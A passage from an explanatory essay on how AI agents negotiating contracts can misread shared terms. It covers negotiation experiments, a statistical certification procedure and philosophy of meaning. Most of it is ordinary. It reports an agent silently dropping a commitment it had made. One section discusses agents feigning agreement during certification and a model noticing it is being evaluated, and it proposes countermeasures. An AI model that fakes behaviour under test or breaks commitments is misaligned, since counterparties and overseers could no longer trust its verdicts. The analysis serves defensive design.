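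| Presupposition mismatch | creates | A clause relies on a "usual" return period that the buyer has never heard of. |
| Pragmatic inference failure | creates | The seller names two carriers, and the buyer infers that it will use no others. |
| Illocutionary force mismatch | creates | The buyer takes "we could ship on Monday" as a promise. |
| Channel and medium distortion | worsens | A summary drops the exceptions at the end of a clause. |
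| Attributional distortion | worsens | The buyer takes a late reply as a sign of fraud and stops asking questions. |
| Repair failure | hides | Nobody asks, and the checker releases the payment. |

The assignments rest on theory, and Abbaschian leaves both *d* and *τ* to be specified for each use. The list is more useful for checking a draft than for measuring how often each item occurs. Abbaschian does include evidence that apparent agreement can be wrong, drawn from about 13,000 expressions in recorded conversations where one person guided another along a route on a map. In some exchanges that looked like successful grounding, the two people had different landmarks in mind, particularly when their maps showed different numbers of the same landmark. A language model did much of the annotation, so Abbaschian treats the result as suggestive.

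### Negotiating over wood, stone and gold

Agents may also agree on every word and still not do what they agreed. A Stanford experiment in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) roughly distinguishes these failures. Two language models buy from a common stock, for example 10 wood, 10 stone and 6 gold. Each has a budget of 18 and a private list of three projects that turn resources into points. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases at the same time. If their combined order for any resource exceeds the stock, both get nothing. A game lasts four rounds.

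Yao and colleagues varied how far the agents' goals conflicted, which they measured by comparing the highest joint score with the sum of what each agent could score alone. They also varied whether the agents kept the same partners and projects from round to round. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in total, covering all pairings. The scenarios were limited to those each model could solve alone when it saw both project lists, so weak arithmetic was unlikely to explain a poor result.

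For comparison, pairs of the same model also played without exchanging messages. Joint efficiency is the pair's score as a share of the best possible one:

| Highest joint score ÷ sum of solo scores | Joint efficiency, no talk | Joint efficiency, with talk | Best outcome reached, no talk | Best outcome reached, with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (conflicting goals) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 7.5% | 33.0% |
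| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | about 19% | about 55% |
| 1.0 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 39.7% | 70.2% |

Talking helped a great deal, but when goals conflicted, the agents still missed the best joint outcome in two out of three rounds. Pairing different models did not generally hurt performance, unlike in the basket task. Under conflicting goals, Sonnet and GPT-5 mini reached 79.8% together, compared with 63.7% for Sonnet and 68.2% for GPT-5 mini when each was paired with a copy of itself.

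The researchers describe four kinds of failure:

- *Missing history.* When one agent's memory was reset after each round, Qwen and GPT-5 mini pairs found the best outcome less often, by 7.7 and 6.3 percentage points. Sonnet pairs did slightly better.
- *Anchoring.* After a round that avoided exceeding the stock but left points on the table, pairs with unchanged projects repeated the same purchases 29.2% of the time.
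- *Equal splits.* In 12.5% of rounds both agents took the same amount of a resource, and nearly half of those rounds fell short of the best outcome.
- *Lost commitments.* Agents agreed on a division and then bought something else. Together they exceeded the stock in 15.7% of all rounds, and a language model acting as judge found a broken commitment in 41.7% of those.

In one game, an agent dropped a commitment it had made. Agent B offered to take 2 stone and 8 wood and leave 8 stone and 2 wood for agent A, which accepted. Each would have earned 9 points. Both agents understood what "8 wood" meant, but at the moment of purchase B recalculated its best order, never mentioned its own offer in its private reasoning, and bought 10 wood. Together they had ordered 12 wood, so both got nothing.

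In another game, the agents had different projects with the same label, "project_c". One agent insisted that project_c required 2 stone, and the other insisted that it required 5 gold and 1 wood. Each was right about its own project. This is the same problem as with "delivered", and the agents never resolved it.

To separate these failures, the researchers ran 120 more games between Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which both agents saw both project lists from the start. The share of rounds in which the judge found that the agents understood the game in incompatible ways fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. The share with a broken commitment barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, and the best outcome became no more frequent (52.9% before, 50.0% after). Anchoring roughly doubled. Sharing the lists almost eliminated misunderstandings, but it did not make the agents better at planning or at keeping commitments.

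The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human readers' labels on a sample of 40 rounds, so the percentages are approximate. Yao and colleagues also could not always distinguish an agent that lost track of its promise from one that broke it for gain. The models were not the strongest available at the time, and newer ones may keep track of a promise more reliably.

A machine checker with a record of B's promise of 8 wood would have rejected the order for 10, whether B had forgotten or was cheating. But it could not have settled the argument about project_c, because each agent's records were correct. The agents had to exchange their definitions, and telling agents to do so seems to help. In 20 games between Qwen and Sonnet with conflicting goals, telling the agents to start by sharing their project details raised the rate of best outcomes from 20.7% to 28.8%. Telling them to reason about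 the other side's goals lowered it to 16.3%. This suggests that asking the other agent what it means works better than guessing, though the sample is small.

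## Testing whether two agents apply a term alike

Two agents can estimate how often they would disagree about a term in ordinary use by judging a larger sample of cases and counting their conflicting verdicts. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure that certifies one term at a time. The procedure draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's notion of stimulus meaning and compares only verdicts, so how each agent represents the concept internally doesn't matter.

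### How a term passes

The agents need a set of cases that both can inspect, each with a permanent public identifier. For a given term, each agent answers every case with assent, dissent or a neutral verdict. All the verdicts go into a public ledger that nobody can alter unnoticed, so an outsider can repeat the calculation later. The procedure takes three counts from the ledger:

- *n*, the cases on which at least one agent gave a definite verdict (assent or dissent);
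- *k*, the cases on which both did;
- *c*, the cases on which one agent assented and the other dissented.

The observed contradiction rate is *p̂* = *c*/*k*. The true rate may be higher, because the agents have judged only a sample. The procedure therefore calculates an upper bound with a formula that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927:

*u* = [ *p̂* + *z*²/(2*k*) + *z* √( *p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*k* + *z*²/(4*k*²) ) ] / (1 + *z*²/*k*)

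Here *z* depends on the confidence level and is 1.645 for 95%. The term passes if *u* is no higher than a limit *τ* chosen by the parties and the coverage, *k*/*n*, reaches a set minimum. From then on, the agents use only certified terms in decisions they have to agree on.

Suppose the seller's and the buyer's agents judge "delivered" on 150 snapshots of past orders. Both can decide 120 of them, only one can decide 20, and neither can decide 10, so coverage is 120/140, or 86%. The agents contradict each other on the 24 snapshots that show the goods on the truck. The observed contradiction rate is therefore 24/120, or 20%, with an upper bound of 27%, which is above any sensible limit.

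The coverage minimum matters more in a contract than in ordinary conversation. Schoenegger and colleagues set it at 10% in their simulations. With a 5% limit, a term could pass on 52 comparisons without a contradiction, even if only one agent had a definite view in another 468 cases. An escrow has to either pay or wait in all 520. Contracting parties should set the minimum close to 100%, or count it as a contradiction when one agent's verdict is neutral and the other's is definite.

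### How many cases it takes

If the agents never contradict each other, the formula simplifies to *u* = *z*²/(*k* + *z*²), or 2.706/(*k* + 2.706) at 95% confidence. This bound falls below 5% at 52 comparisons and below 1% at 268. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons give a bound of 5.9%, which meets a 6% limit but not a 5% one.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest limits of about 2% to 5% where safety is critical and 10% to 20% for exploratory work. Whether 5% is strict enough depends on the number of orders. If the buyer places 200 orders a year with this seller, a term that just meets that limit could lead to ten disputed orders a year.

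Tests with small samples also reject good terms. If two agents contradict each other on 2% of all cases, the chance of finding no contradictions in 52 comparisons is only 0.98⁵², or 35%. A party that wants a term to pass has reason to pay for a larger sample, since a test with more comparisons can allow a few contradictions and still pass the term.

### Whether the guarantee holds

According to the paper's Theorem 1, if a term passes, its true contradiction rate is at most *τ* with a probability of at least the chosen confidence level. The proof relies on a coverage guarantee that Wilson's bound does not have. For example, a term with a true rate just above 5% should fail a 5% limit, but it can pass by showing no contradictions in 52 comparisons. The probability of this is 0.95⁵², or 6.9%, although the theorem allows at most 5%.

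*Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly, 2021) compares several methods and finds that only the Clopper–Pearson method has bounds that always reach the stated level. Wilson's method can still fall short with 250 observations, when a two-sided interval at a nominal 95% can cover the true value only about 93% of the time, according to *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013). Wilson's method is nonetheless a reasonable choice for many purposes. It gives shorter intervals on average than the exact method, and *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends it for small samples.

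The exact method costs little here. For a clean run, its upper bound is the rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^*k* = 0.05. These are the comparisons a term needs at 95% confidence:

| Contradictions found | 5% limit, Wilson | 5% limit, exact | 1% limit, Wilson | 1% limit, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52 | 59 | 268 | 299 |
| 1 | 87 | 93 | 446 | 473 |
| 2 | 118 | 124 | 602 | 628 |

The difference can still change whether a term passes. Two contradictions in 100 comparisons have an exact bound of 6.2%, so the term that passed a 6% limit under Wilson's formula fails under the exact bound. A contract should specify the exact bound, since collecting a few more verdicts takes almost no effort.

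A larger problem is that the theorem can be misread as a guarantee about the terms that passed. It only limits how often a bad term passes. The share of bad terms among the certified ones also depends on how many bad ones the agents tested. Suppose they test 100 terms on 59 cases each and certify only those with no contradictions. They never disagree on 20 of the terms, and their true disagreement rate on the other 80 is just above the 5% limit. All 20 good terms pass, and so do about 4 of the 80, by chance. One certified term in six is then over the limit. Schoenegger and colleagues see the same effect in their analysis of trade-offs, where disagreement stays elevated even under strict limits when few terms are well aligned to begin with.

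The usual correction is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of terms. With ten terms, each would be allowed 0.5%, which requires 104 clean comparisons per term instead of 59. The two agents would then give 2,080 verdicts in total, which takes about an hour if they give them one after another. With 100 terms, the requirement rises only to 149 comparisons per term.

### What the experiments found

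Schoenegger and colleagues first simulated two agents with a vocabulary of six color terms. Each run used 400 cases for certification and held back 600 to measure disagreement afterwards. The limit on disagreement was 5% at 95% confidence. To imitate the unreliability of real models, the simulation turned 5% of verdicts neutral and reversed 1% of the rest. The agents followed identical rules, rules that differed on some terms, or unrelated random rules. The researchers then repeated the procedure with two real language models.

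| Agents | Disagreement, all terms | Disagreement, certified terms only | Terms certified (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, identical rules | 2.1% | 2.1% | 3.8 |
| Simulated, some terms differ | 7.4% | 2.1% | 2.6 |
| Simulated, random rules | 40.7% | 1.8% | 0.2 |
| Fine-tuned language models | 5.3% | 2.6% | 2 |

The noise alone produces the steady 2%. If each agent reverses 1% of its verdicts at random, the two contradict each other in 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 of cases, or 1.98%, even if they mean the same thing. Such agents could pass a 1% limit only by luck. They also lost more than two of their six terms on average, because the test used only some of the cases for each term, and a couple of random reversals can make a term fail when the sample is small.

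Better communication explains little of the fall from 40.7% to 1.8%, even though that fall looks like the best result. In 95 of 100 runs with random rules, no term passed, so the agents had no terms left to use. The 1.8% presumably comes from the other five runs. This is still the right outcome for a contract, because two parties who share no terms should find that out before they sign.

For the test with language models, the researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to moderate online content. They trained each copy on 150 examples, with a different mix of labels so that the copies' judgments would diverge. The six terms were "harmful", "misleading", "sensitive", "spam", "benign" and "escalate". To certify terms, the researchers had both copies judge 120 scenarios and set a limit of 6% on contradictions. Only "benign" (no contradictions) and "sensitive" (2%) passed.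 On 50 new scenarios, disagreement fell from 5.3% with all six terms to 2.6% with those two.

The halving could be due to chance. Two terms and 50 scenarios allow at most 100 comparisons, so 2.6% means one or two contradictions. The experiment shows that the procedure runs on real models, but not how well two strong models from different companies would do. The buyer and the seller are in that situation.

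The agents also lost the terms they most needed. A moderation system that can agree on "benign" and "sensitive" but not on "harmful" or "escalate" cannot decide what to take down or when to call a person. The terms failed partly because the test was small. With 120 cases, a 6% limit and 95% confidence, a term can have at most two contradictions and still pass, so a term with a true contradiction rate of 3%, half the limit, would fail about 70% of the time. A failed term is therefore worth testing on more cases before the parties give it up. If the agents do apply it differently, one can adopt the other's reading and take the test again. Schoenegger and colleagues propose that the agent with more definite verdicts on record should prevail. In a contract, that rule would favor whichever party has done more business, so a seller with thousands of old orders would get to use its own meaning of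 "delivered".

### Choosing the cases

A certificate covers only cases like those in the sample, so a seller that picks the sample could again leave out the orders on the truck. The agents can prevent this by drawing order numbers and moments at random from the full records. To keep either side from steering the draw, each can commit to a secret number before seeing the other's, and they can seed the random generator with the sum.

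The arithmetic also assumes that the cases are independent. Sixty snapshots of one shipment are closer to one case than to sixty. The parties should fix the sample size in advance, because a term with a true disagreement rate just above 5% has a 22% chance of passing a 59-case test at least once in five attempts.

The test is also limited because it gives both agents the same case. This is the only way to isolate a difference in meaning, but during the deal each agent will read its own side's records. Two agents that agree on every shared case can still contradict each other because one record is late or in the wrong unit, as with the Mars orbiter. Certification does not settle which records count, so the contract has to specify them.

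Rare, disputed cases cause the most trouble. Suppose that in one order out of 100 the warehouse accepts part of the shipment and refuses the rest. The seller's agent always calls this "delivered" and the buyer's never does. A random sample of 59 orders contains no such case 55% of the time. Even a very large sample would rightly certify the term, because the agents disagree on only 1% of orders, but those are the orders that end in a dispute. The seller can also make these cases more common, and has a reason to once it knows that a partial shipment releases the money. The rate measured before signing then no longer applies.

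The parties can test a separate sample of each borderline kind of order, such as partial, damaged or misdirected shipments. They should keep these results out of the overall agreement rate, where many easy orders would hide any disagreement. If the agents disagree about one kind, the contract needs a specific rule for it.

### Several terms in one decision

The procedure certifies words one at a time, so agents can agree on each word and still disagree on a phrase made from them. Schoenegger and colleagues give the example of two agents that agree on "high" and on "risk" but not on "high-risk". In a delivery contract, agents could agree on "business" and on "day" but differ over whether Saturday is a business day. Context can also change a word's meaning, since "sensitive" can mean one thing for medical records and another in politics. If the sample includes both fields and only one agent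 makes the distinction, the term will probably fail, as it should. A sample from only one field would not reveal the difference.

The risk of contradiction grows when a decision uses several terms. The paper's Proposition 1 limits how often the agents contradict each other on each certified term, but a payment may depend on "delivered", "undamaged", "on time" and others together. With ten terms, each contradicted in 5% of cases independently, the agents contradict each other on at least one term in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ of cases, or about 40%. Some of those contradictions would not affect the payment, such as a disagreement over "on time" when both agents consider the goods damaged. But guaranteeing an overall rate under 5% would require a limit of 0.5% for each term, which takes 598 comparisons per term without a contradiction.

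Treating the whole condition as one term takes less testing. The agents can judge whether "payment is due" for complete past orders, and 59 comparisons without a contradiction then support a 5% limit on contradictions in the decision itself, including those from compounds and combinations. The result holds only for this condition, so the parties have to repeat the test if they reword the clause, whereas they could use separately certified terms in a new clause at once. The test also doesn't show which term caused a contradiction, so after a failure the agents have to check the individual words.

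### Whether the agents answer honestly

Such testing assumes that the agents' verdicts reflect how they will apply the term in practice. Schoenegger and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could feign agreement to get a term certified and later exploit the difference. It would have to recognize the test, foresee how its answers would affect what it is allowed to do afterward, keep up the pretense through every case and then switch. They considered this "likely beyond current architectures". However, the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

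A seller could also set up the deception without any planning by the model. It could add a line to its agent's prompt telling the agent to count goods on the truck as undelivered whenever a question looks like part of a certification, or it could send one model to the test and use another for business.

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest testing at random times and holding some cases back. The parties could also mix test cases into ordinary requests in the same format, so that an agent can't easily tell them apart, and fix the model and prompt that each side uses, as the travel contract does for its judge. But making the test verdicts binding is better protection. If the seller's agent judged that no order still on a truck was "delivered", the contract can treat those verdicts as the seller's definition and withhold payment until the goods are unloaded. A seller that feigned agreement would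 then have committed itself to the buyer's definition.

An agent can also cheat by deliberately contradicting the other side, so that a term fails and the obligation that depends on it drops out of the contract. The ledger offers some protection, because such an agent has to give strange verdicts on easy cases. Anyone who reads the ledger can see, for example, that it denied the delivery of goods the warehouse had signed for.

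## Whether behavior can settle what a term means

The certification procedure takes its yes, no and neutral verdicts from Quine, who used them to argue that no number of verdicts can determine what a speaker's words mean. If Quine was right, two agents could pass every possible test on a term and still mean different things by it. This matters to the parties to a contract only if the difference could change what somebody owes.

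### The linguist and the rabbit

In 1960 Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider has ever learned. A rabbit runs past, a local speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist writes down "rabbit" as a first guess. To test it, the linguist says "Gavagai?" in various situations and notes whether the speaker agrees, disagrees or does neither. The linguist also has to find out which local word means "yes", for instance by repeating the speaker's own remarks and noting the reply.

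Suppose a linguist is studying a language that has words for "animal", "white" and "rabbit". If the speaker uses only one of these words at a time, the linguist cannot tell by listening alone whether "animal" also applies to the things the speaker called "rabbit". A buyer that reads only the seller's order log has the same problem. The log shows one status at a time, so the buyer has to ask whether an invoiced order still counts as delivered.

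Quine defined the stimulus meaning of a sentence, for a given speaker at a given time, as two sets of stimulations, those that would prompt the speaker to agree with the sentence and those that would prompt disagreement. He chose stimulations, such as patterns of light reaching the eye, because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one. Similarly, an agent that judges orders from records will call an order "delivered" if it is given a forged receipt.

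A speaker's answers also depend on what the speaker knows. Suppose a certain fly is found only where rabbits live. A speaker who knows this and sees the fly may say "gavagai" at a rustle in the grass, when a linguist who doesn't know it would not say "rabbit". Quine saw no test that could separate such knowledge from the meaning of the word.

Even if the linguist and the speaker gave matching answers in every situation, "gavagai" could refer to whole rabbits, undetached parts of rabbits or brief stages in a rabbit's life. Wherever one is present, so are the others, and pointing at one means pointing at all of them. The linguist could try to rule out rabbit parts by pointing to an ear and then a foot and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains that the linguist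 must first have translated the local phrase for "is the same as". If it means "is part of the same rabbit as", a "yes" fits rabbit parts equally well.

### Reference and translation

The rabbit example concerns what a word refers to, a problem philosophers call the inscrutability of reference. Quine found a similar case in Japanese, where the phrase for "five oxen" consists of a number, a word used for counting animals, and a word for "ox". If the counting word belongs with the number, the phrase means "five oxen". If it belongs with the noun, the noun works like "cattle", and the phrase means "five head of cattle". A farmer who orders the oxen gets five animals either way, and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that "there is no question of right and wrong" between the two accounts.

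The indeterminacy of translation is a stronger claim, because it concerns whole sentences. To translate remarks about things that are not in view, a linguist has to divide the language into words and guess which English words and constructions correspond to them. Quine argued that two complete translation manuals could both fit everything the speakers say or would say, yet translate the same sentence in incompatible ways. One translation could even be true and the other false, as long as no observation would lead the speakers to agree with either.

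Quine's argument starts from science, where two theories can fit every possible observation and still differ about things nobody can observe. Suppose two linguists both believe theory A. One attributes A to the speakers they study and the other attributes its rival B, and both attributions fit everything the speakers report observing. Noam Chomsky objected that this is the ordinary gap between theory and evidence, which is no reason to deny that there are facts about physical things such as trees. Quine replied that choosing a theory of nature settles the facts about trees but leaves open whether the speakers believe A or B.

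That reply depends on Quine's view that only facts about behavior are relevant to translation. Someone who thinks facts about how a brain or a program works also matter does not have to accept the reply. Quine also never produced two complete rival translation manuals, since writing the second would take as much work as the first. Critics add that if he is right, people do not determinately know even what they themselves mean.

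Quine thought behavior could settle what some words mean. A word means "not" if adding it turns short sentences that a speaker accepts into ones the speaker rejects, and vice versa. "And" and "or" have similar tests, so two agents can check from their verdicts alone that they combine the conditions of a contract in the same way. "All" has no such test, because whether "all rabbits are timid" is true depends on which things count as rabbits.

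### A rule that changes at 57

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus":

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if *x* and *y* are both below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. "Plus" and "quus" give the same answers for all of those sums, but for 68 and 57, "plus" gives 125 and "quus" gives 5. The person's past answers therefore do not show which rule they were following. Kripke's skeptic adds that recalling an instruction such as "count both heaps together" does not help, because "count" could have an equally odd meaning.

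Suppose two agents both multiply quantity by unit price, but the seller's agent adds a surcharge above 500 units. If every past order was smaller, the agents would agree on the price of each one. Unlike rabbits and rabbit parts, the two rules give different answers to a question the buyer can ask, such as the price of 501 units. But the buyer may not know which question to ask, because infinitely many rules fit any finite list of answers. Reading the seller's pricing code would reveal the surcharge, but a language model has no comparable line of code to read.

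In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) describes an image classifier that learned to label snowy landscapes as wolves because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. He treats this as a case of inscrutable reference, but it is closer to "quus", since one photograph of a wolf on grass could reveal the mistake.

### Interpreting a speaker from scratch

Quine's student Donald Davidson replaced the translator with an interpreter, who tries to work out the conditions under which each of a speaker's sentences is true. For example, the interpreter might conclude that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. The interpreter's evidence is which sentences the speaker holds true, and when. But people hold a sentence true partly because of what it means and partly because of what they believe, and the interpreter knows neither at first.

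Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should make the speaker's behavior as intelligible as possible. Usually this means assuming that the speaker believes what a sensible person in the same place would believe. If it is raining and the speaker says "Es regnet", the interpreter assumes that the speaker has noticed the rain.

The principle of charity does not always single out one interpretation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who calls emeralds blue. This person may use "blue" to mean green and be right about emeralds, or may mean blue and be wrong about their color. Davidson thought that no fact settles which interpretation is correct. For a word like "delivered", more evidence usually helps to tell a false belief from a different meaning. If the seller's agent calls an order delivered while it is on the truck,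 the buyer can show it the truck's location. An agent that then withdraws the claim had a false belief, while one that repeats it probably uses the word differently. The escrow would pay too early in both cases, but the remedy is better records if the agent was mistaken and a new definition if it uses the word differently.

Davidson also accepted that reference is inscrutable. Suppose "Rome" refers to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and "is a city in Italy" applies to areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. "Rome is a city in Italy" is still true, and an interpretation that shifted every other word to match would fit all the evidence. Davidson compared this to measuring temperature in Fahrenheit or centigrade, where either scale works if everyone keeps to it. He concluded that there are still facts about meaning, which people can describe in more than one way. Mixing two scales causes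 harm, as it did with the thruster figures for the Mars orbiter.

### What the inside of a model adds

The philosopher David Lewis gave the interpreter more evidence than Davidson did. In his 1974 version of the problem, the interpreter knows everything about a person called Karl as a physical system and must work out Karl's beliefs, desires and meanings. Chalmers (2025) points out in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that Davidson's interpreter can use only behavior, while Lewis's can also use facts about Karl's internal workings. Lewis did not consider this a practical task, since nobody has complete knowledge of a brain. But researchers can record every weight and activation of an AI model they have access to.

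Chalmers therefore proposes a version for machines, in which the interpreter starts from a system's computation and the relevant facts about its surroundings. His long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of what a system believes, how confidently, and what it is trying to achieve. Two kinds of evidence can link an internal state to a meaning. One is the information it carries, such as whether it is active when a cat is present. The other is its use, such as whether increasing its activity makes the system talk about cats.

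In one experiment that Chalmers describes, researchers trained a model on the board game Othello, then trained small programs called probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the activations so that a black piece read as white, the model chose moves that fit the changed board. The buyer's and seller's agents could be tested the same way. A probe might show whether the seller's model distinguishes goods on a truck from goods in a warehouse, and changing the activations that encode this distinction would show whether its verdict on "delivered" depends on it. This could expose a "quus"-like rule before the odd case arises.

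The methods still have serious limits. Probes need examples for which the researchers already know the right answer, and usually each claim needs its own probe. Editing a fact in a model may change only some of its related answers. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model advised people to fly to Rome to see the tower, but did not name it when prompted with "Rome has a tower called". A model's written reasoning can be wrong about why it gave an answer. The buyer may also have no access to the seller's model, particularly if the seller rents it from a company that keeps the weights private.

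Even full access to an agent's internals might not answer Quine's argument. He accepted that a bilingual person could have a definite way of matching two languages in their nervous system, but argued that another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way. For a contract, this difference can matter only when someone relies on one of the bilinguals to translate.

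### Whether a model's words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the words of a language model have no literal meaning. Their premises are that what a word means on a given occasion depends partly on the speaker's intentions, and that language models have no suitable intentions.

In Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example, a woman called Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for the animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they assume she is talking about the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined the meaning, even though her listeners understood her differently. The intention need not be conscious; it is enough that her concept of the animal led her to use the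 word.

To argue that a model has nothing comparable, they imagine a community whose language has English grammar but very different meanings. If its texts had the same statistical patterns as English texts, a model trained on them would end up with the same weights and produce the same outputs. Nothing in the training would therefore tie the model's words to one set of meanings. This extends the Rome example to a whole language, but it applies only to models trained solely on text, and many models now also learn from images.

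They also argue that a model encodes "bat" the same way whichever sense is intended, but this is true only of the model's input. Its later layers combine each word with the surrounding text, so "bat" is represented differently in a sentence about caves than in one about cricket.

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen give the best reply. In their example, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats this to her teacher. Gödel proved it, so Lucy has said something false about Peano. She knows nothing true about him, but her word refers to him because she got it from people who use it for him. A language model also gets its words from people who use them meaningfully. Hattiangadi and Schoubye respond that Lucy must at least intend to use the name as others do, and that a model cannot have that intention. Mandelkern and Linzen see no clear argument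 that it cannot, because such an intention involves so little. Their reply seems strong for names and technical terms, whose public use is settled. It helps less with "suitable", because public use does not determine what a particular speaker has in mind.

The disagreement affects how the parties should write a contract. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of a book is meaningful, because a person wrote the book and the copier preserved the text. By the same reasoning, a definition that people wrote and an agent copied unchanged into a contract keeps its meaning. On their view, if the agent composed the definition, there would be no fact about what it meant. The parties avoid this problem if the people or organizations behind the agents read the definitions and adopt them as their own.

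### When one agent's concept must exist in the other's

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) starts from Quine's observation that two models can make the same predictions and have entirely different internal structures. It then proves conditions under which a concept in one model must still be expressible in the other.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same two observations, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each model explains them with a latent variable, which is a quantity that the agent does not observe directly. Alice's is *Λ_A* and Bob's is *Λ_B*. The latents may be quite different, but both models assign the same probability to every combination of *X*₁ and *X*₂. The theorem uses two conditions:

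- Mediation: the latent accounts for everything the two observations have in common. Once its value is known, they are independent, so *P*(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *Λ*) = *P*(*X*₁ | *Λ*) × *P*(*X*₂ | *Λ*).
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out the latent, so *Λ* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂) for some functions *f*₁ and *f*₂.

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's and Bob's latents both satisfy mediation. Alice's latent is then guaranteed to be a function of any mediating latent Bob might use if and only if hers also satisfies redundancy.

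To see why redundancy is sufficient, suppose Bob's latent has the value *b*, and let *v* be a possible value of Alice's. Let *q* be the probability, given *b*, that *f*₁(*X*₁) = *v*. Because *f*₁(*X*₁) and *f*₂(*X*₂) are always equal, *q* is also the probability that *f*₂(*X*₂) = *v* and the probability that both equal *v*. But the observations are independent given Bob's latent, so the probability that both equal *v* is *q* × *q*. Therefore *q* = *q*², which means *q* is 0 or 1, so Alice's latent can have only one value once Bob's is known.

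Redundancy is also necessary. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since it trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent has to be a function of any latent Bob might use, it has to be a function of *X*₁. By the same argument, it has to be a function of *X*₂.

Temperature is the standard example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large portion gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, which satisfies redundancy. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of the molecules in two distant portions are nearly independent, which satisfies mediation. Anyone whose model explains what the portions have in common must therefore be able to work out the temperature from that model, even if they have no word for temperature.

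The result gives some support to the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth's idea that many different kinds of minds will settle on much the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. The paper gives two reasons to expect this. A natural latent contains the least information that any mediating variable can, so it suits a system with limited capacity. It also contains the most information that can be read from each observation separately, so it suits a system that cannot rely on any single input. Neither reason proves that an actual system will learn such concepts, which would have to be tested in experiments on trained models.

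### The coin example

Real observations usually satisfy the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation is off by *ε*₁ bits and redundancy by *ε*₂, knowing Bob's latent leaves at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

In their example, Carol has a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value. She flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Suppose Alice's model contains only the majority result of the first batch, while Bob's contains the coin's bias. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so *ε*₁ = 0. The second batch almost always has the same majority as the first, and it leaves an average of *ε*₂ = 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first majority. Knowing the bias therefore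 leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits, of uncertainty about that majority. A more careful calculation lowers the limit to about 0.058.

Almost all of that uncertainty comes from the 6% of coins with biases between about 0.47 and 0.53. A batch of 1,000 flips gives an estimate of the bias to within about 0.03, so the majority is in serious doubt only for these coins, where calling it is close to a guess. A contract that required a supplier to be "usually on time" would have the same problem. Two auditors with separate samples of 1,000 deliveries would nearly always agree, but they could easily disagree about a supplier that is on time about half the time, and such suppliers are the ones likely to dispute the result.

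### What the theorem requires

The agents must make the same predictions about the same observations and agree on how to divide those observations into parts. In the escrow example, the parts could be the warehouse's receipts and the buyer's stock counts. Either record shows whether the goods have reached the warehouse, and that fact explains most of what the records have in common, so "in the warehouse" is close to a natural latent.

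The seller's order system records nothing after the pick-up and doesn't predict either record, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The language model behind the seller's agent probably can predict both, and should be able to express the buyer's concept. It can still use "delivered" to mean the pick-up, because the theorem concerns the concepts an agent has available, not the words it uses for them.

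"A hotel suitable for a family" meets the conditions much less well. Let *X*₁ be a hotel's photographs and *X*₂ its reviews. Photographs can show a pool but not the noise from a nightclub next door. Suppose every hotel on a shortlist looks suitable in its photographs, but the reviews reveal a serious problem with one in five. The photographs then leave all 0.72 bits of uncertainty about suitability, so redundancy fails.

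Mediation fails too, because knowing that a hotel is suitable does not explain the connection between its photographs and its reviews. Two suitable hotels can differ greatly in price, and an expensive one will tend to have both elegant photographs and reviews that mention elegance. The agents may also make different predictions if one has learned mainly from business travelers' reviews. Bob could therefore explain all the photographs and reviews with price, location and age, and have nothing that corresponds to Alice's "suitable".

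The evidence is better divided by family, so that *X*₁ is the ratings of 500 families and *X*₂ is the ratings of another 500. The share of satisfied families then behaves like the bias of Carol's coin, so two agents should both be able to express "at least 80% of families were satisfied". But this condition differs from the original one, and a hotel that meets it may still have no room for a child who uses a wheelchair.

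### Which disputes change what somebody owes

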